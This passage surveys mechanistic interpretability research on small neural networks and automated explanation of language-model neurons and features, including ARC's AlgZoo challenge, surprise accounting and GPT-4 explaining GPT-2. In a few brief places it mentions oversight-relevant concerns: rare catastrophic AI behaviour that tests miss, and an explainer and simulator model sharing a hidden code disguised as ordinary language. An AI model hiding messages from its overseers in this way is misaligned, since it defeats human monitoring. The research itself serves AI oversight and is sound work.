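Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network, but when they fail to explain a large one, its size could be the reason. Some therefore study small networks, including ones that would fit on a single page, trained on simple tasks such as adding or comparing numbers. The researchers know the right output for every input and are far more intelligent than the networks, so these should be the easiest case for the strong claim.

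### Addition on a clock face

In the best-known success, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in 2023 how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had learned modular addition. This is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three. The network had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours.

The network treats each number as an angle, like the position of a clock hand. It does this on several clocks at once, whose hands turn at different speeds. On each clock, it combines the two angles by a rule from school trigonometry:

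cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers and w is the speed of the hand. The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over all the clocks. For the right answer, every cosine is 1, its highest possible value. A wrong answer may come close to 1 on one clock but not on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing activity that did not belong to these few clocks, and the network performed no worse. The network had more than 200,000 weights, yet its method can be described in a paragraph. This is about as close as anyone has come to finding the simple rules behind a network's numbers, as Kepler did for Brahe's tables.

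The explanation did not cover every network that learns the task. Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some use a different method, which they named the Pizza. Such a network takes the midpoint between two points on a circle. The direction of the midpoint depends on the sum of the two numbers, but if the points lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network needs other circles to get the answer. According to a summary by IAIFI, an institute for physics and AI in Massachusetts, small changes to a network's design can switch it abruptly from one method to another. Earlier accounts had also treated one layer of neurons as a black box. In 2024, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues worked out that in Pizza networks the neurons in this layer together approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve.

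### An explanation that needed revision

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda extended this work in 2023 to other ways of combining things. In one task, the networks had to combine two rearrangements of five objects, such as playing cards. Five cards can be rearranged in 120 ways, and doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix, multiply the two matrices, and choose the answer whose matrix fits the product.

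Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks with the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their networks seemed to sort the rearrangements into families. One family might contain every rearrangement that moves the first card to third place, and another might contain every rearrangement that moves the card in third place to fifth. If a rearrangement from the first family is followed by one from the second, the first card must end up in fifth place, and enough facts of this kind leave only one possible answer.

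In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues found structure in these networks that both earlier accounts had missed, and offered a fuller account that partly reconciles them. They also tested their explanation in a new way, by turning it into a proof that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. The proof took about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. Those explanations left out too much for anyone to derive a network's performance from them, although both had looked convincing and had experiments behind them.

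### Deducing how well a network performs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, uses a similar test. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, which ARC offers as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand AI systems completely. ARC thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

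For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of its performance deduced from its structure rather than from running it on samples. If a network chooses between ten answers, "10 per cent" is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, though a very crude one.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of the difference. Suppose a rough look at a network suggests its average output is 0, but we then try a hundred inputs and the output is 1 every time. A pollster would conclude that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator may adjust its estimate for only those hundred inputs, because its analysis of the structure gives no reason to expect the same output from the untried ones. Sampling can show that the result must have a reason, but it can't identify that reason.

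ARC judges these estimates in two ways. The simpler is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat because a laptop can run ten thousand random trials of a tiny network almost instantly. For a network that is right about 95 per cent of the time, that many trials would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

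The stricter way is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves. A coincidence with a probability of one half counts as 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as 10 bits. An explanation adds surprise of its own when it relies on checking that some weights happen to have convenient values. The total is this surprise plus whatever remains surprising about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no greater than the amount of selection training has done. If only about one in a trillion random settings of the weights would perform as well as the trained network, that amount is 40 bits.

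### A network with ten weights

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. Each network reads the list one number at a time and updates a set of hidden neurons:

- At the start, every hidden neuron is zero: h₀ = 0.
- At each step, the network combines the old values with the new number: hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ).
- After the last of n numbers, it gives each position a score: scores = W_oh hₙ.

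The three W's are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, as in the staircase network. The network's answer is the position with the highest score.

The smallest of these networks that ARC describes has two hidden neurons and 10 weights. It reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's researchers used what they learned from it to design a perfect version by hand. If we call the neurons P and Q and the new number at each step x, P becomes ReLU(x − P + Q) and Q becomes ReLU(−x + P − Q). The score for the first position is P − Q, and for the second it is Q − P.

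| Numbers | P, Q after the first | P, Q after the second | Scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, −2 | First |
| 5, 3 | 5, 0 | 0, 2 | −2, 2 | Second |
| −4, 1 | 0, 4 | 5, 0 | 5, −5 | First |

P and Q together store the first number, with its sign. At the second step, the network subtracts this number from the second number, and the sign of the difference decides the answer.

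The trained network's weights have the same signs as those in this design, but slightly different sizes. The difference between its two scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive. If the coefficients were equal, the network would never make a mistake. Their values depend on which of six regions the pair falls in. In four regions the coefficients differ, but in a direction that cannot cause a mistake. In the other two they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate as accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

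The surprise in this explanation comes from three sets of checks:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four harmless regions.
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two regions, at 11 bits each.

The total is then 40 bits, and almost nothing about the accuracy is left to explain. ARC thinks training plausibly did about 40 bits of selection, since it probably had to bring the coefficients that close together. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

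### From 32 weights to 432

A network with four hidden neurons that reads three numbers has 32 weights and an accuracy of 98.5 per cent. ARC could no longer justify checking every region separately, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several regions at once. Its estimates are about as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than in the first case. Its researchers again designed an improved version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

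ARC's next subject has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has 432 weights. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them is hopeless, and the researchers looked for features instead. They began with two neurons that take almost no input from the others. At each step, neuron 2 becomes the sum of the previous values of neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 4 becomes the new number minus that same sum, or zero if the result is negative. Three more neurons build on these two. If the numbers so far are 4, 9, 6 and 7, the five neurons hold approximately these values:

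| Neuron | What it represents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number before the latest | 9 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the second-to-last number | 2 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the third-to-last number | 0 |

If all the relevant numbers are negative, zero takes the place of the largest. Neurons 7 and 1 show how this helps. The largest number exceeds the latest by 2, but the difference disappears if we leave out the third-to-last number. So the third-to-last number, 9, must be the largest, and the largest of the rest, 7, is the second-largest overall.

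ARC's researchers used this idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is right 99 per cent of the time, so they clearly understand a good way to do the task. But they could not fully explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the researchers could not match most of the network's neurons to those in their design. Their descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and are less accurate for the more complex ones. Nobody has deduced from these features that the trained network should be right 95.3 per cent of the time and not, say, 80 per cent.

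The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Nanda and colleagues found a short description of the method used by a network about 500 times larger than this 432-weight one, although they did not have to meet ARC's standard. Their network performs modular addition, which has a regularity that the network uses throughout. The 432-weight network seems to combine a neat method with a good deal that is ad hoc.

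### Attempts to finish the job

ARC challenged others to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy from its structure, and to do so as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be right by luck, so the method has to work on average over many slightly altered versions of the network.

Readers on LessWrong soon posted partial analyses. One reader studied four neurons, three of which ARC had already described, and found that a simple formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the signals arriving at them. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The reader had not studied most of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

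Another reader, Martin Keane, set every number in the list except the two largest to zero and found that the network then made no mistakes, so the smaller numbers must cause its errors. He also found that disabling almost any neuron greatly reduced its accuracy. He later described the hidden neurons' combined activity as a path that spirals over time, whose angle indicates a position in the list. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, helps separate the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest.

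A commenter asked Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane worked out which neurons are at zero at each step, because the rest of the calculation is then ordinary matrix multiplication. But he needed a different matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. He wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for, and his posts don't give an estimate of the accuracy.

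As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge, or a serious attempt at it by an AI agent working alone. The challenge is recent and few people seem to have tried it, so this is much weaker evidence against the strong claim than decades of failure would be.

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons with random weights. They estimate the network's average output without running any inputs through it. They start with the statistics of the inputs, calculate the averages and correlations of the first layer's activations, use those to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which describe how far the distribution of activations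 departs from a bell curve.

For networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random trials, it estimated probabilities a hundred times too small for those trials to detect, with a typical error of less than 30 per cent.

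Wu and colleagues leave open whether such methods can match sampling for networks that are narrow, trained, or very deep. ARC's unsolved network is narrow and trained, and it is also fairly deep because it applies its weights ten times in succession.

In 2026 ARC also launched a public contest to improve its methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, describes the task as estimating the average outputs of a network with 256 neurons per layer and a depth of 32. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry reports that clever sampling was still the best approach in that phase. Some entrants used AI systems, and one recalled that OpenAI's Sol model had not found any significant improvements on its own. ARC offers separate prizes for the best ideas, and its guidelines for these discourage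 code that a language model has optimised until nobody can follow it. An AI system could therefore do well in the rankings without adding to anyone's understanding.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation of a network may pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined a network trained to compute XOR, the rule that the staircase lamp follows. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every circuit in it and search widely for ways to interpret the circuits.

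They followed the two main strategies that researchers use on larger networks. One is to find a circuit first and then interpret it:

1. Delete every neuron and connection outside the circuit, and check that what remains still computes XOR. In this network, 85 circuits passed.
2. Assign each neuron in the circuit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activations. Each circuit had on average 535.8 assignments in which everything fitted together.

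The other strategy is to propose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. For example, a network might compute "at least one switch is up, and not both", or "the first is up and the second isn't, or the other way round". To test whether a neuron represents a step in the algorithm, researchers copy its activation from one run into another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies.

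In our hand-made staircase network, for example, neuron B represents "both up". If we run the network with one switch up but copy in B's value from a run with both up, the lamp turns off, as the algorithm "at least one, and not both" predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on their trained network and found both in it, with 159 ways in total to match the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons.

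Together the two strategies produced 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers repeated the experiment with other networks and tasks, and no network had exactly one explanation. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000, although the researchers did not count every possibility.

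They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but they found 3,209 valid ones in its last few layers alone. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

Dennett suggested that a mind with more to do can be interpreted in fewer ways. The results partly support him. When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logical rules at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of rules rose from one to four, but showed no clear change after that. Neurons a network doesn't need seem to create rival explanations, and extra tasks seem to eliminate some of those explanations.

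The count is less damaging than it sounds. Two explanations are classed as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a small network can contain several copies of a calculation. Also, a circuit that still works when the rest of the network is removed isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on. Many of these explanations might fail a stricter test, whereas the philosophers' rival interpretations were supposed to fit all possible evidence.

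Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses:

- Accept any explanation that allows people to predict and control the network, whether or not it is the only one.
- Prefer the circuit with the fewest parts. In their experiments this did not leave a single winner, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.
- Require an explanation to account for every part of the network, and to justify leaving anything out.
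- Test each explanation in many different ways, as Vilas and colleagues recommend.
- Accept that there may be no unique answer. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions.

ARC's standard fits the first response. If two explanations both reach the required accuracy with an acceptable amount of computation, ARC has no reason to choose between them.

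### Whether the standard is too strict

ARC may have understood the 432-weight network rather well by everyday standards, which don't require being able to calculate a system's performance from its design. It found features that nobody had put there, showed how five neurons compute them, and designed a more accurate network on the same principle.

Other researchers have accepted a lower standard. In 2023 Stephen Casper of MIT challenged people to recover the rules he had used to label the training data of two small networks. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he counts the second as solved, with some reservations, even though the winners explained how the network worked without finding the rule. The proofs about card rearrangements set an intermediate standard, because they guarantee a minimum accuracy without having to predict the exact figure.

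ARC asks for more because it wants to estimate the chance that an AI system will do something catastrophic, which might happen too rarely for any test to reveal. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knew this could measure the three probabilities in about three million trials and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸, but without knowing it, they would need around 10¹⁸ trials. An explanation that is right about most of a network might miss such an event, since the event could depend on the small errors that ARC was unable to track. For other purposes, such as finding out why a model often makes a certain mistake, a partial explanation may be enough.

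ARC's standard is weaker than the everyday one in one respect, because no person needs to be able to follow the explanation. ARC expects that the full explanation of a large network may be as long as the network and just as unreadable. An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate. The work on random networks shows how different estimation and understanding can be, because those networks have learned nothing that anyone could explain. If a superintelligence met ARC's standard for a human brain, it could predict what the brain does but might not have an explanation in the sense of a shorter description.

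ARC conjectures that an adequate explanation exists for every network, and that finding it takes about as much computation as training did. The second part assumes that the explainer can follow training from the start. Wu and colleagues also think that estimates for trained networks will probably require a record of how training changed the weights. If they are right, the final weights may not be enough in practice, even though they determine everything the network does. A developer could keep such a record for an AI system, but nobody has one for a human brain, and a scan would not supply it.

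### Networks trained to be easier to explain

The five neurons that ARC could describe in the 432-weight network have few strong connections. This suggests training whole networks to have few connections. Barez and colleagues include this approach, called weight-sparse training, among several ways to make networks interpretable by design.

In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task well. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

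One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. One neuron in the circuit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second neuron to copy its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit tracks whether one list is inside another, which determines how many brackets the model should close. It averages a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute this average, and found that the model did make mistakes on long lists. Correctly predicting new mistakes is a harder test of an explanation than fitting known behaviour.

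These results fall well short of ARC's standard. Each circuit covers one simple task, not the whole model. The researchers identified each circuit by removing everything else, and many rival circuits can pass that type of test. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

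The method requires control over training, and an interpreter given a finished network or a brain scan doesn't have that control. Gao and his colleagues have begun to work around this by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate each model's activations into the other's. Their early results are promising, but an explanation of the sparse model applies to the original only as far as the translation is accurate.

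## Experiments in which stronger models explain weaker ones

People produced nearly all the explanations of tiny networks, so those results show little about how much a more capable explainer would help. Researchers can test this more directly by having language models write the explanations. They keep the model being explained fixed, replace a weaker explainer with a stronger one, and measure whether the explanations improve.

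### How to score an explanation

The usual procedure comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Besides the subject, it needs an explainer, which describes the subject's neurons, and a simulator, which tests the descriptions. For each neuron, the researchers take four steps:

1. Run the subject on tens of thousands of short texts and record how active the neuron is at each word or part of a word.
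2. Show the explainer some of the texts that activate the neuron most, with the activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the simulator the description and some new texts without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each word.
4. Calculate the explanation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in proportion, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

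In an invented example, the explainer has described a neuron as responding to "days of the week", and the simulator reads the text "Meet me Monday, not Friday evening".

| Word | Predicted activation | Real activation |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | 0 | 0 |
| me | 0 | 0 |
| Monday | 8 | 10 |
| not | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 8 | 2 |
| evening | 0 | 0 |

The predictions average 2.67 and the real activations average 2. For each word, we subtract these averages from the prediction and the real activation, then multiply the two differences. The products add up to 64. The squared differences add up to 85.3 for the predictions and 80 for the real activations. The score is 64 / √(85.3 × 80), or about 0.77.

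This neuron responds mainly to Monday, so the description is too broad. But if the text had been "Meet me Monday, not tomorrow evening", the simulator would have predicted 8 for Monday and 0 for everything else, and the same description would have scored a perfect 1.

The choice of test texts therefore matters a lot. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out in *Automated Interpretability* that random texts are often useless because most neurons are rarely active. Researchers usually mix random texts with some that activate the neuron strongly.

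### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a far less capable model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2019. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and only about 1,700, or 0.6 per cent, scored at least 0.8. In one layer that the researchers used for comparisons, the average score was 0.147, even on the mixed texts. OpenAI reported that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 failed to understand many of the interesting ones.

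The average score rose with the explainer's capability, though only slowly according to Atkinson and Feucht, and fell steeply as the subject model grew. We would expect both trends if a wider capability gap helps. But larger subjects differ from smaller ones in more than capability. For example, OpenAI suggests that the later layers of large models may be harder to explain. People also wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

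A high score turned out to be weak evidence that an explanation was right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. They tested each neuron on sentences containing things its description covered, and searched for other text that activated it. The neurons were active in only 64 per cent of the cases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

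Within this group, explanations with higher scores were no more accurate than the rest. Huang and colleagues explain that each score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. A sample this small will seldom include the near misses that would expose an overly broad description, just as the text without Friday does not.

They also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their descriptions suggested. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from one run into another should change how the model completes a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence of such effects.

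Bills and colleagues did not claim to have explained the neurons' effects. OpenAI's example is a neuron that is active at full stops. It might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might keep count of the sentences, and the description "full stops" would score equally well either way. The description would also not explain how earlier layers recognise a full stop, and OpenAI warns that a description of a mere correlation may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. The score therefore mostly measures readout. Even a description with a perfect score would not explain the mechanism, no matter how capable the explainer that produced it by this procedure.

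### Does a stronger explainer help?

Later work mostly explains features instead of neurons. Researchers extract the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the subject's activations as combinations of a few items from a very long list. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built an open-source pipeline for explaining features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their explainer model writes a description of each feature from 40 short passages that activate it. They score the description mainly with two tests that require less computation than simulation. In detection, another model predicts whether a whole passage should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it classifies whether the words highlighted in a passage fit the description.

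Larger explainers got higher scores, but the benefit seemed to level off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not do much better than Llama 3.1 70B, and both did about as well as a person. EleutherAI, where several of the researchers work, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama and $8,500 with Claude. Paulo and colleagues caution that they had developed their prompts for Llama, and that Claude might have done better with prompts developed for it. The two models were also fairly close in ability, so a small difference between them is only weak evidence of a limit.

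Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in networks that process images. They divided each picture into 16 squares, had a separate model describe each square, and gave these captions to Google's Gemma 4 models, which served as both explainer and simulator. The average explanation scores were 0.20 for the version with 2 billion weights, 0.33 for 4 billion, 0.35 for 12 billion and 0.33 for 26 billion. When they shuffled the captions, the score dropped to about zero, so the models were using information from the captions.

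The levelling off has several possible causes. The same model did both the explaining and the simulating, so we can't tell which of the two stopped improving in larger versions. All the versions also depended on the same captions. If a feature responded to something the captions left out, no explainer could have found what the feature was responding to.

GPT-4's disadvantage against human explainers in 2023 was evidently not permanent. In a small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, participants explained two features and predicted their activations. Gemma scored 0.66 on a feature for branches and 0.88 on one for water, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Two features are too few to establish that models now explain better than people.

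Another comparison shows larger gains from capability. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected explanations that three general-purpose models had written for Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features. They asked another model to write texts that fitted each explanation and measured how often these texts activated the feature. The table gives the percentages for one layer of each subject. The last column covers explainers the researchers trained themselves.

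| Subject | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Specially trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 39 | 40 | 46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 54 | 56 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 38 | 35 | 44 | 54 |

GPT-5 did nearly twice as well as GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, on the first subject, but slightly worse on the largest one. Greater capability seems to help an explainer, but not reliably.

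None of these studies tests a gap in ability nearly as large as the one in the strong claim. A superintelligence might be further ahead of GPT-5 than GPT-5 is of GPT-4o-mini, and might invent methods that no current model would. Results from a few models that all learned from much the same human writing are a poor basis for extrapolating that far. They do count against the more modest claim that each step up in general ability brings a predictable step up in understanding.

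### Small explainers with special training

The last column of the table belongs to models with 8 to 27 billion weights, which are almost certainly much smaller than GPT-5. He and colleagues trained them in three stages:

1. They started from a version of the subject itself and inserted the feature directly into its activations. (The technique comes from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.) The explainer learned to reproduce existing descriptions of some features.
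2. It then wrote several descriptions for each of a new set of features. Another model wrote texts to fit each description, and the researchers measured how strongly the texts activated the feature.
3. They trained the explainer to prefer the description that had worked best over a plausible one that had worked less well. They repeated the last two stages once with the improved explainer.

The trained explainers were often more specific. For one feature, Neuronpedia's default description mentioned coding syntax and web development, while the trained explainer identified the programming language Dart and some of its libraries. A text based on the trained explainer's description activated the feature strongly, but a text based on the default description did not activate it at all.

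Part of this advantage arises because the test is similar to the task the explainers were trained on. On a different measure, how well a description identifies the inputs that activate a feature, GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better in one of the layers tested. The trained explainers also received the feature itself, while the general models received only examples of text. None of the explainers was very good in absolute terms. In another layer of Gemma-2-27B, the best one succeeded only 27 per cent of the time.

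Each explainer began as a version of its subject, which may also have helped. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports experiments in which models learned to describe their own features, predict the effects of changing their activations, and identify which words had determined an answer. A model trained this way explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the others were more capable.

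This counts somewhat against the strong claim, because it suggests that likeness to the subject can matter more than general ability. It doesn't refute the claim, since a superintelligence could train a copy of the subject to explain the original. But the superintelligence would still need a way to test whether the copy's descriptions were correct.

### What holds the scores down

If stronger explainers bring limited gains, the explainers may have reached their own limit, the scoring may not detect further improvement, or the neurons and features may have no short description. There is evidence for all three, most strikingly for the last.

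Bills and colleagues kept GPT-4 as the explainer but searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe than single neurons. GPT-4 described a combination, they adjusted the combination to fit the predictions from that description, and they repeated the process. The average score in the comparison layer rose from 0.147 to 0.718. Because the search optimized the score directly, 0.718 is probably inflated, but no change of explainer has produced an improvement anywhere near as large. Paulo and colleagues likewise found that features from sparse autoencoders scored well above single neurons.

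Some features that are hard to describe by their inputs are easy to describe by their effects. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. They argue that such cases may matter more as the models being explained become more capable. To predict exactly when a feature will be active, an explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it, but the feature's effect on the output may be much simpler. This offers some hope to people interpreting a system more capable than they are.

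A description's score also depends on the scoring method and the model used as the simulator. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because a model can easily see whether the highlighted words belong to a web address. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, where the simulator had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature. Simulation scores rose when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Llama as the simulator, so a low score may reflect a weak simulator rather than a bad description. A superintelligence could write a perfect description that only another superintelligence could use, and it would score low with a weaker simulator.

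People might not be able to use that description either. An explainer and a simulator could also come to share a code that looks like ordinary language but conveys something else. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

Chance also affects the scores of individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features on a fresh random sample of texts from the same collection. On three of their four measures, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as they would by chance. Average scores were much steadier. In one model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. Averages can therefore still be useful for comparing explainers, even though a single feature's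 score from one sample means little.

An explainer can also fail because of the examples it is given. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is most active for the word "buffer". When the explainer was given only the passages that activated the feature most, it described the concept of a buffer, and the description scored 0.74 on detection. When it was given passages from the whole range of activations, its description also included "buff" and the television heroine Buffy, and scored 0.93. This method probably misses features that depend on long stretches of text, because each passage is only 32 words or word-parts long. A more intelligent explainer might guess at the text outside the passage, but it could not check its guess without more data.

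*DECODE* (2026) compares three independently written explanations for each of 16,384 features in Gemma-2-9B and scores each explanation in three ways. If one explainer gives a different account and scores badly, it probably made a mistake. If all three score badly, the problem is more likely to be the feature or the procedure. All three could also agree and be wrong, because they can share the same weaknesses.

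### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by building a subject whose correct explanation they already know. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues developed a method that uses a language model to describe anything that turns text into a number. Atkinson and Feucht describe a test of this method in which each subject was built to respond to a particular property of text, such as sarcasm or a connection with mathematics. The method identified 88 per cent of these properties, and about 67 per cent with added noise or restrictions on the texts it could use. The first figure may be too high, because the method drew its examples from the same dataset that defined the properties.

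The method has also been used on brain scans to explain the activity in a small region while someone listens to language. Nobody knows the correct explanation for that activity. The explanation scores for the brain were much lower than those for the early layers of BERT, an older language model, but similar to those for its middle layers.

In 2023 Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT published a collection of hidden functions, including numerical formulas and rules about words. An agent based on GPT-4 could try any input and see the output, then had to describe the function. It often experimented sensibly, but its descriptions of almost half the functions were inaccurate. It tended to get the overall pattern right and miss exceptions that applied only to a small range of inputs.

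These tests give the interpreter only a subject's inputs and outputs. In a stricter test, it receives the weights and has to recover the program they carry out. Researchers at DeepMind made this possible in 2023 with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list or counts how often each letter occurs, into the weights of a transformer. In 2024 Hannes Thurnherr and Kaspar Riesen trained a model on many programs paired with their compiled weights. When the model was given the weights of new networks, more than 30 per cent of the programs it produced matched the original exactly, and more than 70 per cent did the same thing as the original.

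That is explanation in the full sense, but compiled networks are unusually tidy, because Tracr gives each piece of information its own place in the activations. Every network in the test was also built from a short program. Trained networks may lack one or both of these properties. The interpreter could do only this task, so its success is not evidence that general intelligence would be enough.

Specialized models have also done well at recovering source code from compiled software. In 2024 Hanzhuo Tan and colleagues released LLM4Decompile, a family of models with 1.3 to 33 billion weights that translate machine code back into the programming language C. The researchers counted a translation as successful if it compiled and passed the original program's tests. Their models succeeded more than twice as often as GPT-4o, which is much more capable in general. But a translation can pass the tests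 and still use a different method from the original.

### Agents that run experiments

Some recent systems test descriptions as a sceptical human researcher would, by trying to disprove them with new inputs. MAIA, a 2024 agent that studies image networks, can create and edit pictures and measure how a neuron responds before it chooses the next experiment. Its developers tested it on artificial neurons whose behaviour they had specified. According to Atkinson and Feucht, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of a method that does no experiments, and slightly preferred them to descriptions by people with the same tools. *SAGE* (2025) divides similar work on language models among several agents, all based on GPT-5. One proposes up to four explanations of a feature, and others design experiments, analyse the results and review the conclusions.

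MAIA and SAGE mostly study one neuron or feature at a time, but explaining a mechanism also requires showing how its parts combine. In 2026 Aryaman Arora and colleagues published ADAG, which automates this for circuits in language models. It starts from a graph of the features that contributed to a particular answer and groups those with similar causes and effects. An explainer then describes what each group does, and a simulator tests the description. ADAG recovered understandable versions of circuits that people had already analysed. It also found groups of features in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed to harmful advice, and adjusting these groups changed the model's behaviour.

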